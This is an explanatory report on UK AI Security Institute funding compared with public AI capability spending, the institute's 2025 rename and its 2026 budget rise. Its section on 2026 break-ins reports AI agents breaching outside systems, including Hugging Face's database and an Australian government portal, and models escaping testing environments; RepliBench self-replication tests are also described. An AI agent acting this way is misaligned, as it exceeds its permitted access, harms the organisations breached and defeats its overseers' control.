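That £20 million equals the unexplained discrepancy between the figures that HM Treasury and Professional Security (2026) gave for the Sovereign AI Unit. If the Treasury's figure of £120 million is right, the unit and the institute gained the same amount, so the difference did not change.

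The size of the whole AI package gives some support to the higher figure. On Budget day, City AM reported a total of more than £700 million, and the items on techUK's list add up to that only if the extra £20 million is included. But City AM's total may include items that techUK left out, such as £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

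The figures also do not fully separate safety spending from other AI spending. The Treasury said Sovereign AI's research contracts would cover AI security and assurance as well as health and care, so some of the unit's new money may pay for safety work. A £20 million change in a £1.4 billion gap is too small to support any claim about the government's priorities.

More money for public computers could have changed the ratio, but neither the Treasury's announcement nor techUK's list includes any. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports that UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, had asked for more investment in computing before the Budget. The Budget announced a Data Centre Covenant, but that is a set of tests for large data centres to meet, not a fund. Keeping the ratio at 6.8 to 1 would have taken about £675 million more for capability, nearly as much as the entire AI package, and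 both lists are very unlikely to have left out a sum that large.

### How much depends on the definition?

The next table shows the gap under other definitions of capability, just before and just after the October 2026 Budget. In every row, the institute's funding is £240 million before the Budget and £360 million after it.

| Definition of capability | Ratio before | Ratio after | Change in the difference |
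|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing, companies and Growth Zones | 6.8 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | Up £20 million |
| The same, plus Edinburgh | 9.9 to 1 | 7 to 1 | Up £20 million |
| AIRR only | 4.2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | Down £120 million |
| AIRR and Edinburgh | 7.3 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 | Down £120 million |
| Action Plan's £2 billion less the institute, plus the Budget's money for companies, skills and adoption | 7.3 to 1 | 5.7 to 1 | Up £166 million |
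| AI computing, companies and Growth Zones, plus all of UKRI's AI funding | 13.5 to 1 | 9.4 to 1 | Up £20 million |

One could reasonably count only spending on computers. The Sovereign AI Unit will spend part of its money on shares, and the UK government said in the Spending Review that its fiscal rules recognise the financial assets it holds. Shares may keep or gain value, whereas a supercomputer wears out. Excluding the unit reduces the gap to 2.8 to 1, or £640 million, and reverses the direction in which the difference has changed, because the Budget gave nothing to the AIRR.

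The gap is larger when measured with the widest official total for the Action Plan. Excluding the institute's money, that total is £1.76 billion, a ratio of 7.3 to 1, or 10.5 to 1 with Edinburgh. In October 2026 these ratios fall to 5.3 and 7.4 to 1 if the only new money added to the total is the £140 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. But the £1.76 billion also covers skills and adoption, so the new total should include the Budget's £128 million for local growth and public services and at least £18 million for a chip design academy. The ratio is then 5.7 to 1, or 7.8 to 1 with Edinburgh.

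The row that includes UKRI's money is an upper limit, because the other totals may already include some of the £1.6 billion the UK government announced. Adding Edinburgh would give a ratio of 11.4 to 1, with an even greater risk of double counting.

Two other uncertain items change the main ratio of 4.9 to 1 only slightly. It falls to 4.6 to 1 if the money for chip purchases comes out of the Sovereign AI Unit's budget, and rises to 5.2 to 1 if the UK government's £100 million competition for start-ups is separate from the unit's £500 million.

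Changing what counts as safety spending makes more difference. techUK put the Budget's AI security measures at more than £415 million, including the institute's £120 million. The other £295 million is for protection against biological threats and cyber attacks, and much of it will pay for using AI as a defence. Adding all £295 million to the institute's funding would reduce the gap to 2.7 to 1, but that would be a broader comparison of security spending, since most of those projects do not test AI models. The National Agentic Security Unit is closer to the institute's work, and adding only its £40 million gives 4.4 to 1.

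The institute will also use some of the AIRR's machines, but DSIT has not said how many. If the institute received 5% of the computing that the new £1 billion buys, moving that £50 million to its side of the comparison would lower the ratio from 4.9:1 to 4.2:1.

### Yearly amounts, inflation and actual spending

Averaging over the same four years doesn't change the ratio. The institute's average rises from £60 million a year to £90 million, and the capability average is about £442 million. Averaging would, however, lower the 2023 peak from 16:1 to about 11:1 if the £1.6 billion for computing was meant for the three years to March 2026 and the Taskforce's £100 million for two years. The yearly amounts would then be £533 million and £50 million.

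Individual years may differ a lot from the average. In its roadmap for public computing, DSIT expected AIRR investment to pass £300 million in 2029. That is five times the £60 million DSIT had planned for the institute in 2029/30, but three times the £100 million the institute would have if the new money is spread over the final three years. In that case, the institute would get nothing extra in 2026/27, and the yearly ratio wouldn't fall until April 2027.

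The later years are also the least certain. The government said in the Spending Review that in 2027 it would review the budgets for 2028/29 and 2029/30. At least half of the institute's £360 million falls in those two years, assuming it arrives evenly. More than half of the AIRR's money also falls in them, because its spending is due to rise each year.

Including the national supercomputer, the difference in pounds has grown even after adjusting for inflation. It rose from £1.5 billion in November 2023 to £2.16 billion in October 2026. Spread evenly over the four years from April 2026, £2.16 billion is worth about £1.97 billion in 2023/24 money if prices rise at 2% a year, or £1.89 billion if they rise at 3%. Inflation makes little difference to the ratio between the two amounts, since it reduces the value of both.

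General inflation is a poor guide to what either budget can buy, though. DSIT's twentyfold target depends on the price of computing falling to about a quarter of what it was for Isambard-AI. If it does, the AIRR's £1 billion will buy machines that would have cost £4.3 billion at the earlier price, or about 12 times the institute's budget. The institute spends mainly on specialists, whose pay is more likely to rise. The institute's share of the cash could keep growing while the government's computing power grows much faster than the institute's team of testers.

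The gap is smallest when measured by actual spending. By March 2026, the government had probably spent most of the £300 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn, both of which were running, and had given £8 million to the OpenBind drug discovery project. The institute and its predecessor had received at most about £169 million. The ratio is 1.8 to 1, a difference of about £140 million. If the government had also paid for the £36 million Cambridge upgrade by then, the ratio would be 2 to 1.

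These are estimates from announced sums, because there are no complete figures for actual spending on either side. If half of the original £100 million went to the adoption work that stayed in DSIT, the ratio is between 2.6 and 2.9 to 1. The gap in actual spending should widen from 2027, when the large AIRR purchases are due to start.

### Which conclusions hold on every definition?

The ratio fell in October 2026 on all six definitions in the table above, because the institute's four-year funding rose by half while capability money rose by no more than about 16% on any of them. No correction to the Sovereign AI Unit's figure would reverse the fall, which depends only on the institute receiving its £120 million within the four years.

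Funding for capability has exceeded funding for the institute at every date since November 2023, whichever version of the comparison is used. In spring 2023, the two were equal if the exascale computer is left out.

The difference in pounds is larger than it was in August 2024 on every definition of capability. Even the AIRR alone now receives £640 million more than the institute, compared with £200 million more then. Part of that increase arises because the current figures cover four years and the earlier ones covered a shorter period. But if the earlier figures covered two years, the yearly difference still rose from £100 million to £160 million.

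The table of five dates makes the rise in the ratio between August 2024 and June 2025 look more certain than it is. If only half of the Taskforce's £100 million was for safety, the starting ratio was at least 6 to 1, so the June 2025 ratio of 6.3 to 1 was hardly a change. If only the AIRR is counted, the ratio would have fallen to 4.2 to 1.

The gap has narrowed since 2023 only if the cancelled promises are counted. With them, the ratio fell from 16:1 in November 2023 to 7:1 in October 2026, but without them it rose from 3:1 to 4.9:1, or to 7:1 if Edinburgh is included. For 2023, 3:1 is the better measure of the money the government had set aside, while 16:1 is a fair measure of what ministers told the public they would do.

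### Comparisons in the press and official documents

News reports and official documents have tended to list the two budgets together without calculating a ratio. In June 2025, Civil Service World correctly reported that £240 million of the Action Plan's £2 billion would go to the institute. Dividing £2 billion by £240 million gives 8.3 to 1, but that counts the institute's funding on both sides. Subtracting the institute's share from the £2 billion first gives the correct ratio of 7.3 to 1.

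DSIT's report on the plan's first year describes £2 billion as the commitment to expand computing. Dividing that by £240 million again gives 8.3 to 1. Nothing needs to be subtracted this time, because the £2 billion in the computing roadmap includes Edinburgh and excludes the institute. The two ratios match only because two different budgets happen to round to the same number.

According to techUK's breakdown, about 59% of the £700 million AI package was for security, including the institute, and £140 million, or 20%, went to the Sovereign AI Unit. City AM's Budget-day headline said that the Chancellor, John Healey, had bet the £700 million on AI "to boost British tech firms", but comparing the full sum with the institute's £120 million would wrongly imply that companies got almost six times as much.

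## Did the 2025 change of name affect the institute's funding?

The new name probably had little or no effect on the institute's funding. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the government planned a slightly smaller yearly budget for it. The Treasury announced a large increase in October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into other organisations' computers. Ministers did narrow the institute's remit when they renamed it, by removing bias from the subjects it covers.

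### What Peter Kyle announced

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the dangers the institute would concentrate on: the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

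Kyle also announced that the institute would assess advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The team's subjects included how to stop people making child abuse images with AI. The institute would work on cyber security with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and with the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

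According to the release, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said other parts of his department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition, and through work on AI assurance (checking that AI products are safe and reliable).

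On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that the change would bring the institute in line with what the public expected of such a body. He had also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (free to download) or closed.

Kyle did not mention the institute's budget in the release, the statement or the letter. He gave the institute a new team and a broad range of models to test without saying who would pay, so the money probably had to come from its existing budget. He argued that the change would help the economy, because people who trusted AI would be more willing to use it. The release also covered an agreement that the new Sovereign AI Unit had negotiated with the AI company Anthropic on using AI in public services.

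### Did the institute retreat from safety?

Several journalists and researchers thought so. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that the institute had stopped watching for harms to society and no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control. He linked this to American politics. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, also saw a move away from the institute's earlier caution.

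The most specific complaint was that the government had removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, said he was "deeply concerned" about this, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and warned that ignoring the problem could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

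Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, welcomed the possibility that the institute would study the dangers of using AI in defence, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would let systems through before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators kept apart from partnerships with industry.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the opposite complaint. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), its head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risks, and she would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology. Bhatti and Meyer disagreed about the same announcement mostly because "safety" covers both discrimination by an algorithm and a model that helps someone build a weapon.

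Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start.

The critics have the stronger argument on bias. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute in 2023, he said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, as The Independent recalled. According to Meyer, the institute had also invited grant applications on the subjects Kyle was now setting aside. Kyle's claim about what the team had "always" focused on was therefore at best selective. His assurance that other programmes would cover bias also looks weak, because techUK noted in October 2026 that the government's plan for independent AI assurance still had no funding line of its own.

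Meyer's reading was wrong about loss of control. Kyle warned in the February statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to other machines. Models at the time could complete many of the steps but not the whole process. In July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on alignment, or making AI systems act as intended.

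The institute also continued some research on society. That summer, its researchers and others from several universities published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which measured how far chatbots could shift the political views of almost 77,000 people. Meyer thought the institute had dropped several subjects, including manipulation of public opinion.

### What happened to the money?

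Any effect of the new name on the institute's funding should appear in the budgets that ministers set after February 2025. These are hard to compare with earlier funding because there is no yearly figure from before the change. The first yearly figure, £66 million for 2025/26, came out in April 2025, two months after Kyle's speech in Munich. It is weak evidence either way, because the Treasury had fixed the department's total for that year before the speech. Kyle could still have changed the institute's share, but DSIT called the money "continued investment", which suggests that he kept it roughly the same.

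DSIT later added £3 million to that year's figure, possibly because of the new criminal misuse team, but the sum is small enough to be an ordinary adjustment. DSIT also recorded zero research spending for the institute in 2024/25, but this probably reflects a change in bookkeeping, so it doesn't show that the new name brought in money either.

The June 2025 Spending Review was the first real test of whether the change of name affected funding, because ministers were setting budgets for several years at once. The institute received £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025/26. DSIT's later explanation doesn't support reading this cut as a retreat from safety, although the same government made it after announcing the new name. DSIT said the figure was enough "to maintain current operations", which is a reason to hold a budget steady, not to do less safety work. If dropping bias from the institute's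 work had saved a noticeable amount, DSIT could have said so when it published the lower figure.

In October 2026 the Treasury gave the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, which is also difficult to reconcile with a deliberate retreat. These are all part of the technical safety work that critics thought was in danger. The institute had the same name at both funding decisions, so the name can't explain why one was a small cut and the other a large rise. Circumstances had changed between the two decisions, as had the Prime Minister and the Chancellor.

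### The break-ins of 2026

The most serious incidents began while companies were training or testing their own models. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and reached its production database. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude had also breached outside systems. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reported that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Google and Meta each disclosed an escape from a testing environment.

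An OpenAI agent got past its restrictions and into the Australian government's official portal for Medicare statistics, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. TechRadar dates the break-in to June, but it became public only in September.

On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, said in a speech at Imperial College London that a similar breach in Britain was "likely, if not inevitable". He announced that the institute, the NCSC and the culture department would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Qazinform reported that the government was doing this because such incidents could spread faster and further than the emergencies its existing arrangements were built for. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the speech contained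 no timetable, new regulatory powers or obligations on AI developers.

Narayan also confirmed that the institute was testing the newest American models again. TechRadar reported that President Trump had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold their latest models from British testers until US testing was complete. Ministers would have struggled to justify £120 million for an institute that could not examine the most capable systems.

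Britain announced the funding 12 days after the speech. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, a report by the news agency AFP, cited the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as background to the announcement. It also described an emergency two days earlier, when governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. LBC reported that 32 government services in Britain went offline for a time.

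The PHP emergency is unlikely to have caused the increase. A department can't prepare a package of several hundred million pounds in two days, and techUK had already asked for more money for the institute in its Budget submission. The summer's break-ins are a much more likely cause, but the Treasury did not cite any incident when it explained the institute's £120 million. It said only that the money would keep Britain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks", and that investors would have more confidence in a country that managed those risks. The link between the break-ins and the increase is therefore inferred from timing. It is still stronger than the link to the name change, because the gap is a few months instead of 20 and the incidents are the sort of danger the institute exists to study.

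### Where the AI security money went

techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in the October 2026 Budget. The institute's £120 million is 29% of that. The table also includes two smaller sums that techUK did not list.

| Measure | Amount | Purpose | Listed in techUK's £415 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures | Yes |
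| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Research, tests of new models and technical standards | Yes |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | Yes |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | Using AI agents to defend against cyber attacks | Yes |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Monitoring rogue AI agents and responding to incidents | No |
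| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils | No |

The first four amounts add up to exactly £415 million, so techUK's figure almost certainly leaves out the National Agentic Security Unit, even though techUK put a plus sign after the figure. Professional Security also reported the unit's £40 million separately from £154 million for cyber defences, which combines the money for the vulnerability centre and the Cyber Shield with the £24 million that City AM reported for public services. Adding the unit's money brings the total to £455 million and lowers the institute's share to 26%. Also adding the money for public services brings the total to £479 million and lowers the share to 25%.

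The largest item is £165 million for biology. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for wider surveillance and for countermeasures against the most dangerous pathogens. On top of the public money, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute tests models from both companies. The credits don't compromise that testing, because the laboratory isn't meant to evaluate the models, but they do bring the government closer to the firms that Khlaaf wanted its evaluators kept apart from.

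The security minister, Dan Jarvis, set out the idea for the Cyber Shield in April 2026, before the summer's break-ins. He did so after Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from public release because it had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. Jarvis was also responding to hostile states. The NCSC had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in the previous year, twice as many as the year before. The £60 million includes a £25 million fund to support British AI and cyber security firms.

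James Mackay, who runs the cyber security training company MetaCompliance, told Professional Security that nobody yet knew when these defensive tools would be ready or how far they would act without human oversight. His concern is fair, since the programme relies on AI agents, and given what agents had done that summer.

Of the six measures, the National Agentic Security Unit is the most clearly connected to the break-ins, because ministers created it to deal with such incidents. It also overlaps with the job Narayan had given the institute and the NCSC two weeks earlier. If the institute runs the unit, the institute's share of the £479 million would be a third, but the published accounts of the Budget do not identify which body will run it.

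### Did the word "security" make money easier to win?

The change of name could plausibly have increased the institute's funding. Ministers of any party find it hard to refuse money for national security, and the 2025 Spending Review listed security ahead of health and the economy among its priorities. The UK government confirmed a rise in defence spending to 2.6% of GDP from 2027 and gave the intelligence agencies an extra £600 million in real terms. An institute with "security" in its name, and with new partners in defence and policing, might have expected to share in these increases.

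The change of name did not affect the institute's funding. The Spending Review, four months after the new name was announced in Munich, was the best opportunity for it to bring in more money, but the institute's yearly budget went down. The money was also in DSIT's settlement, as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, rather than in the defence and intelligence budgets. The new name might have prevented a deeper cut, but there is no evidence that anyone proposed one.

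The October 2026 Budget offers more support for the idea that the change of name affected funding, since the Treasury listed the institute's £120 million under "AI Security" and Jarvis helped announce the package. But the Budget described the work as testing new models and studying their risks, which the institute had also done under its old name. In the same announcement, Narayan spoke of Britain leading the world in "AI safety and security". If the institute had still been called the AI Safety Institute, it could have made the same request after the same summer and would probably have got a similar answer.

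The partnerships that came with the new name may have helped funding indirectly by winning the security minister's support, which is useful when the Treasury is dividing up money. In April 2026 Jarvis cited the institute's testing of Mythos as evidence that the government was responding to the threat (UK government, *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026). But the institute had been studying weapons and cyber attacks since 2023, so Jarvis would have had reason to value it anyway. The business case for the £120 million, if the Cabinet Office publishes it, would show whether officials relied on the defence and Home Office work that Kyle added in 2025 or on the earlier model testing.

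## Is the institute short of money?

The institute could use more money, mainly for research by outside scientists, but in 2026 it also had two problems that a bigger budget would not easily have solved. Its chief scientist and several colleagues left to found a nonprofit that competes with it for the same specialists. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from British testers, and the institute had no legal power to demand access.

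### What the budget buys

By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff. In DSIT's annual report, the department's top official, Emran Mian, also praised the institute's free testing software, Inspect, as an international reference point for testing AI.

In a recent study, the AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight models that anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Ministers can use such results to judge how soon a dangerous skill will be freely available, after which no company can withdraw it.

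The AI Security Institute lists £66 million a year among its resources but gives no salary figures. The budget also pays for policy and operations teams, computing and grants, so dividing it by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, much more than they are likely to earn. If each specialist cost £200,000 a year, including pension and taxes, a hundred would cost £20 million. The £200,000 is an assumption, but technical salaries probably take up well under half of the budget.

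Some of the rest goes to researchers outside the institute. The institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Researchers and nonprofits in any country could apply for up to £200,000 each, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. The institute gave priority to work that would not happen without the grant.

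The Alignment Project is larger. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Amazon's cloud business added up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries (DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Divided equally, the £27 million would be about £450,000 per project.

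DSIT did not publish the government's share of the £27 million. It is at most £21.4 million, because OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and probably less, because Microsoft and other partners also contributed. The partners' money pays for research that the institute's budget does not have to cover. But some of it comes from companies whose models the institute tests, which poses a risk to the institute's independence. That risk is small for now, since OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of one year's budget and goes to outside researchers.

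### Time on public supercomputers

DSIT has not published the size of the institute's share of the AIRR, but the terms for other users give a sense of scale. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers projects no cash, but between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI over six or 12 months. (A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip.) Companies that the Sovereign AI Unit backs can get up to 1 million GPU hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

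Isambard-AI has 5,444 of these chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Running all of them day and night for a year would provide about 48 million GPU hours, so the largest UKRI award is about 3% of a year's capacity.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the institute's access is worth. If the £225 million machine lasts five years, each GPU hour costs the taxpayer about 94p, before electricity and staff. A tenth of Isambard-AI's time would then be worth about £4.5 million a year, or 7% of the institute's £66 million. Nobody has said that the institute gets a tenth, but even this generous guess gives a modest sum. The "£1.5 billion of compute" to which the institute claims priority access is the price of the machines, so it is a poor guide to the value of the institute's time on them.

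If the AIRR grows twentyfold by 2030 as planned, the same share of it would give the institute 20 times as much computing with no increase in its own budget.

Extra computing time helps some of the institute's work more than the rest. Its researchers can run open-weight models on the AIRR, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally don't share the files for their closed models, so tests of those models probably run mostly on the companies' computers.

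Public spending on computing probably supports AI safety mainly through the institute's share. UKRI's priorities for its awards include materials, nuclear fusion and medical research, while the UK government's call in June 2025 listed basic AI research, biology, materials, and defence and national security. Neither list includes AI safety, although a safety project might qualify as basic AI research.

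### The case for more money

AI models have improved much faster than the institute's funding has grown. The length of the cyber tasks they can complete has been doubling every five months. At that rate it would grow more than 700-fold in four years, though the trend may not last. The October 2026 increase raises the institute's planned four-year funding by only half.

This matters only if better models cost more to test, and they probably do. Testers commonly pay human experts to attempt the same tasks, to learn how hard each one is. One expert attempt at each of 50 one-hour tasks takes 50 hours. If each task takes a working week instead, the total is about 2,000 hours, more than a year's work for one person. With longer tasks, the model also has to run for longer, and somebody has to check a longer record of what it did.

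AI tools can do some of this checking, and running a model of a given ability tends to get cheaper over time. The institute hasn't published the cost of a typical test, so we don't know how quickly its bills are rising, but a 700-fold increase is very unlikely.

Ministers have also given the institute more to do. It now has a criminal misuse team, a role in containing incidents with AI agents and the job of publishing proposed international standards. In September 2026 Andy Burnham went to the United Nations to argue that the institute should play a leading part in AI regulation and safety, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute needs more staff to do all this and keep testing every major model than it would need for testing alone.

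The government itself has supplied another argument. According to Professional Security, the October Budget said that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure". In DSIT's February release, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption". If ministers are right, the benefits of the computing programme depend partly on the institute's work, and an extra pound for testing could produce more growth than an extra pound for computers.

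Cost is also a barrier, however. In polling by techUK and the research company Public First in March 2026, high upfront costs were among the main obstacles to adoption for firms of every size. A small manufacturer that can't afford an AI system still won't buy one just because the institute has tested the model behind it. Ministers also haven't shown that the institute's tests make people trust AI more. Their argument is a good reason to fund some testing, but it doesn't show how much is enough.

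techUK, which had asked for more money for the institute before the Budget, called it one of Britain's "most credible contributions to the international AI ecosystem" and a real source of expertise and influence. It welcomed the extra £120 million as a win. techUK speaks for technology companies, which benefit when Britain has a good reputation for AI security, but they would also have to deal with a more powerful tester. Its support is therefore more than simple self-interest.

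Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, gave the most specific evidence of a shortage. His team had reviewed more than 800 applications to the Alignment Project from 42 countries and found about 100 of them very promising, but was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to fund them. He was appealing for donors at the time, so he had a reason to stress the shortfall. But his evidence was based on actual proposals, while most claims about underfunding are based on general impressions.

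The fund grew by about £12 million between its launch and February 2026, which may have closed much of that gap. But it supported only about 60 projects in the first round. If the other 40 or so were as good as Irving thought, the institute could have usefully spent several million pounds more without hiring anyone.

### Why the ratio proves little

The case for more money does not depend on the 4.9 to 1 ratio between capability funding and the institute's funding. Supercomputers cost more than research teams. The £225 million for Isambard-AI would have funded the whole institute for more than three years at £66 million a year. A government that cared equally about AI capability and AI safety would probably still spend much more on capability.

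This explains the AIRR's budget better than the Sovereign AI Unit's. The unit's £640 million goes largely on research contracts and investments in companies, which have no fixed price, so ministers could have chosen a much smaller sum. Its budget does reflect a political preference for supporting British companies, but that does not necessarily imply a preference against safety.

The ratio also doesn't measure what more money would achieve. It would be 4.9 to 1 whether the institute had many good projects it couldn't afford or had nothing useful left to buy. A fair test would compare what another £10 million would achieve in each programme. The institute might fund about 20 more alignment projects at the first round's average grant. The AIRR would get about 11 million GPU hours at Isambard-AI's cost. Those hours might help researchers find a new drug, and the alignment projects might prevent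 an accident that nobody can put a price on, but there is no agreed way to compare the two benefits.

DSIT's stated reason for the lower budget, that it would maintain current operations, doesn't show that those operations were large enough.

Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, called the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. This makes it hard to argue that Britain neglects AI safety compared with other countries, though all of them could be spending too little.

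### Can the institute hire enough people?

The difficulty of hiring is a more serious objection to a rapid increase in funding. In 2026 Irving left to start Sequent, a nonprofit that researches the alignment of very advanced AI. Two other founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from the institute's alignment team, and more members of that team were to follow. Sequent aimed to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley, California.

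In their announcement, the founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers was one of the limits on spending in the field. They meant people who could help start new organisations, and admitted that their own recruitment might make the shortage worse. The institute has the same problem, since it needs senior scientists to lead any new teams.

The nonprofit soon changed its name to Resolution and received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At $1.33 to the pound, that is £120 million, the same as the institute's increase in the October Budget. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. About a third of the money, $52 million, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, so even this funder saw recruitment as a risk.

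Resolution says it pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, though it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. The institute can't offer shares either. Higher salaries would help the institute compete, so its hiring problem is partly about money, but Resolution's founders did not say they had left because of pay. They wanted to build a large organisation for the theory of alignment, and a government body with many other duties might not have let them do that, whatever it paid them.

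The institute's hiring record suggests that it could still use much of its new money. It went from no staff in spring 2023 to over 100 technical staff by January 2026, or about three more each month. At that pace it would add about 110 between April 2027 and March 2030. If each cost £200,000 a year, the extra pay would reach £22 million a year by the end of that period. The October increase would be worth £40 million a year if the Treasury spreads it over those three years, leaving at least £18 million a year for grants, computing and other costs.

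Growth at that pace is plausible but not certain, because the early recruits may have been the easiest to attract and Resolution did not exist when they joined. An increase several times as large would be much harder to spend well. The institute could pass more of the money to outside researchers, but some of them would be people it had hoped to hire.

### The interruption of September 2026

The institute can test a closed model only if the company that makes it agrees. In September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and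 still had early access to some of the most capable models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The reason became clearer later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Mint's account of the Politico report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises President Trump on cyber security, though many headlines attributed it to Trump himself.

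A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own computer systems before the companies shared the models with allies. That is reasonable, because the models can find ways to break into computers. The wait would merely delay British testing, as long as the companies held back their models until the institute had tested them. But if they released a model as soon as the American tests ended, the institute would lose its chance to find problems before the public could use the model.

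The dispute also embarrassed Burnham, who was promoting the institute in New York that week. He had called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American companies could again give Britain early access to their AI models without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Testing had resumed by the next day, and the British government credited this to its work with the developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

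It is less clear which models the institute got back. Infosecurity Magazine named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House's request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. ITPro reported that the institute again had access to major American models before release, which probably included OpenAI's and Anthropic's. None of these reports mentions Mythos 5.1.

During an interruption, the institute can still study open-weight models. By its own figures, these can do roughly what the best closed models could do in cyber security four to seven months earlier. Studying them is useful for research, but the results would come too late to warn about a closed model that is about to go on sale.

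More money would not have prevented the interruption. The institute had the staff and equipment to test the models, and OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with it. The decision was made in Washington, and the British government got it reversed through diplomacy.

### What the law requires of AI companies

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Its website describes it as a directorate, a division of a government department. Companies submit their models voluntarily, so Anthropic broke no rule when it withheld Mythos 5.1. The institute can warn ministers about a dangerous model, but it can't order the company to fix it.

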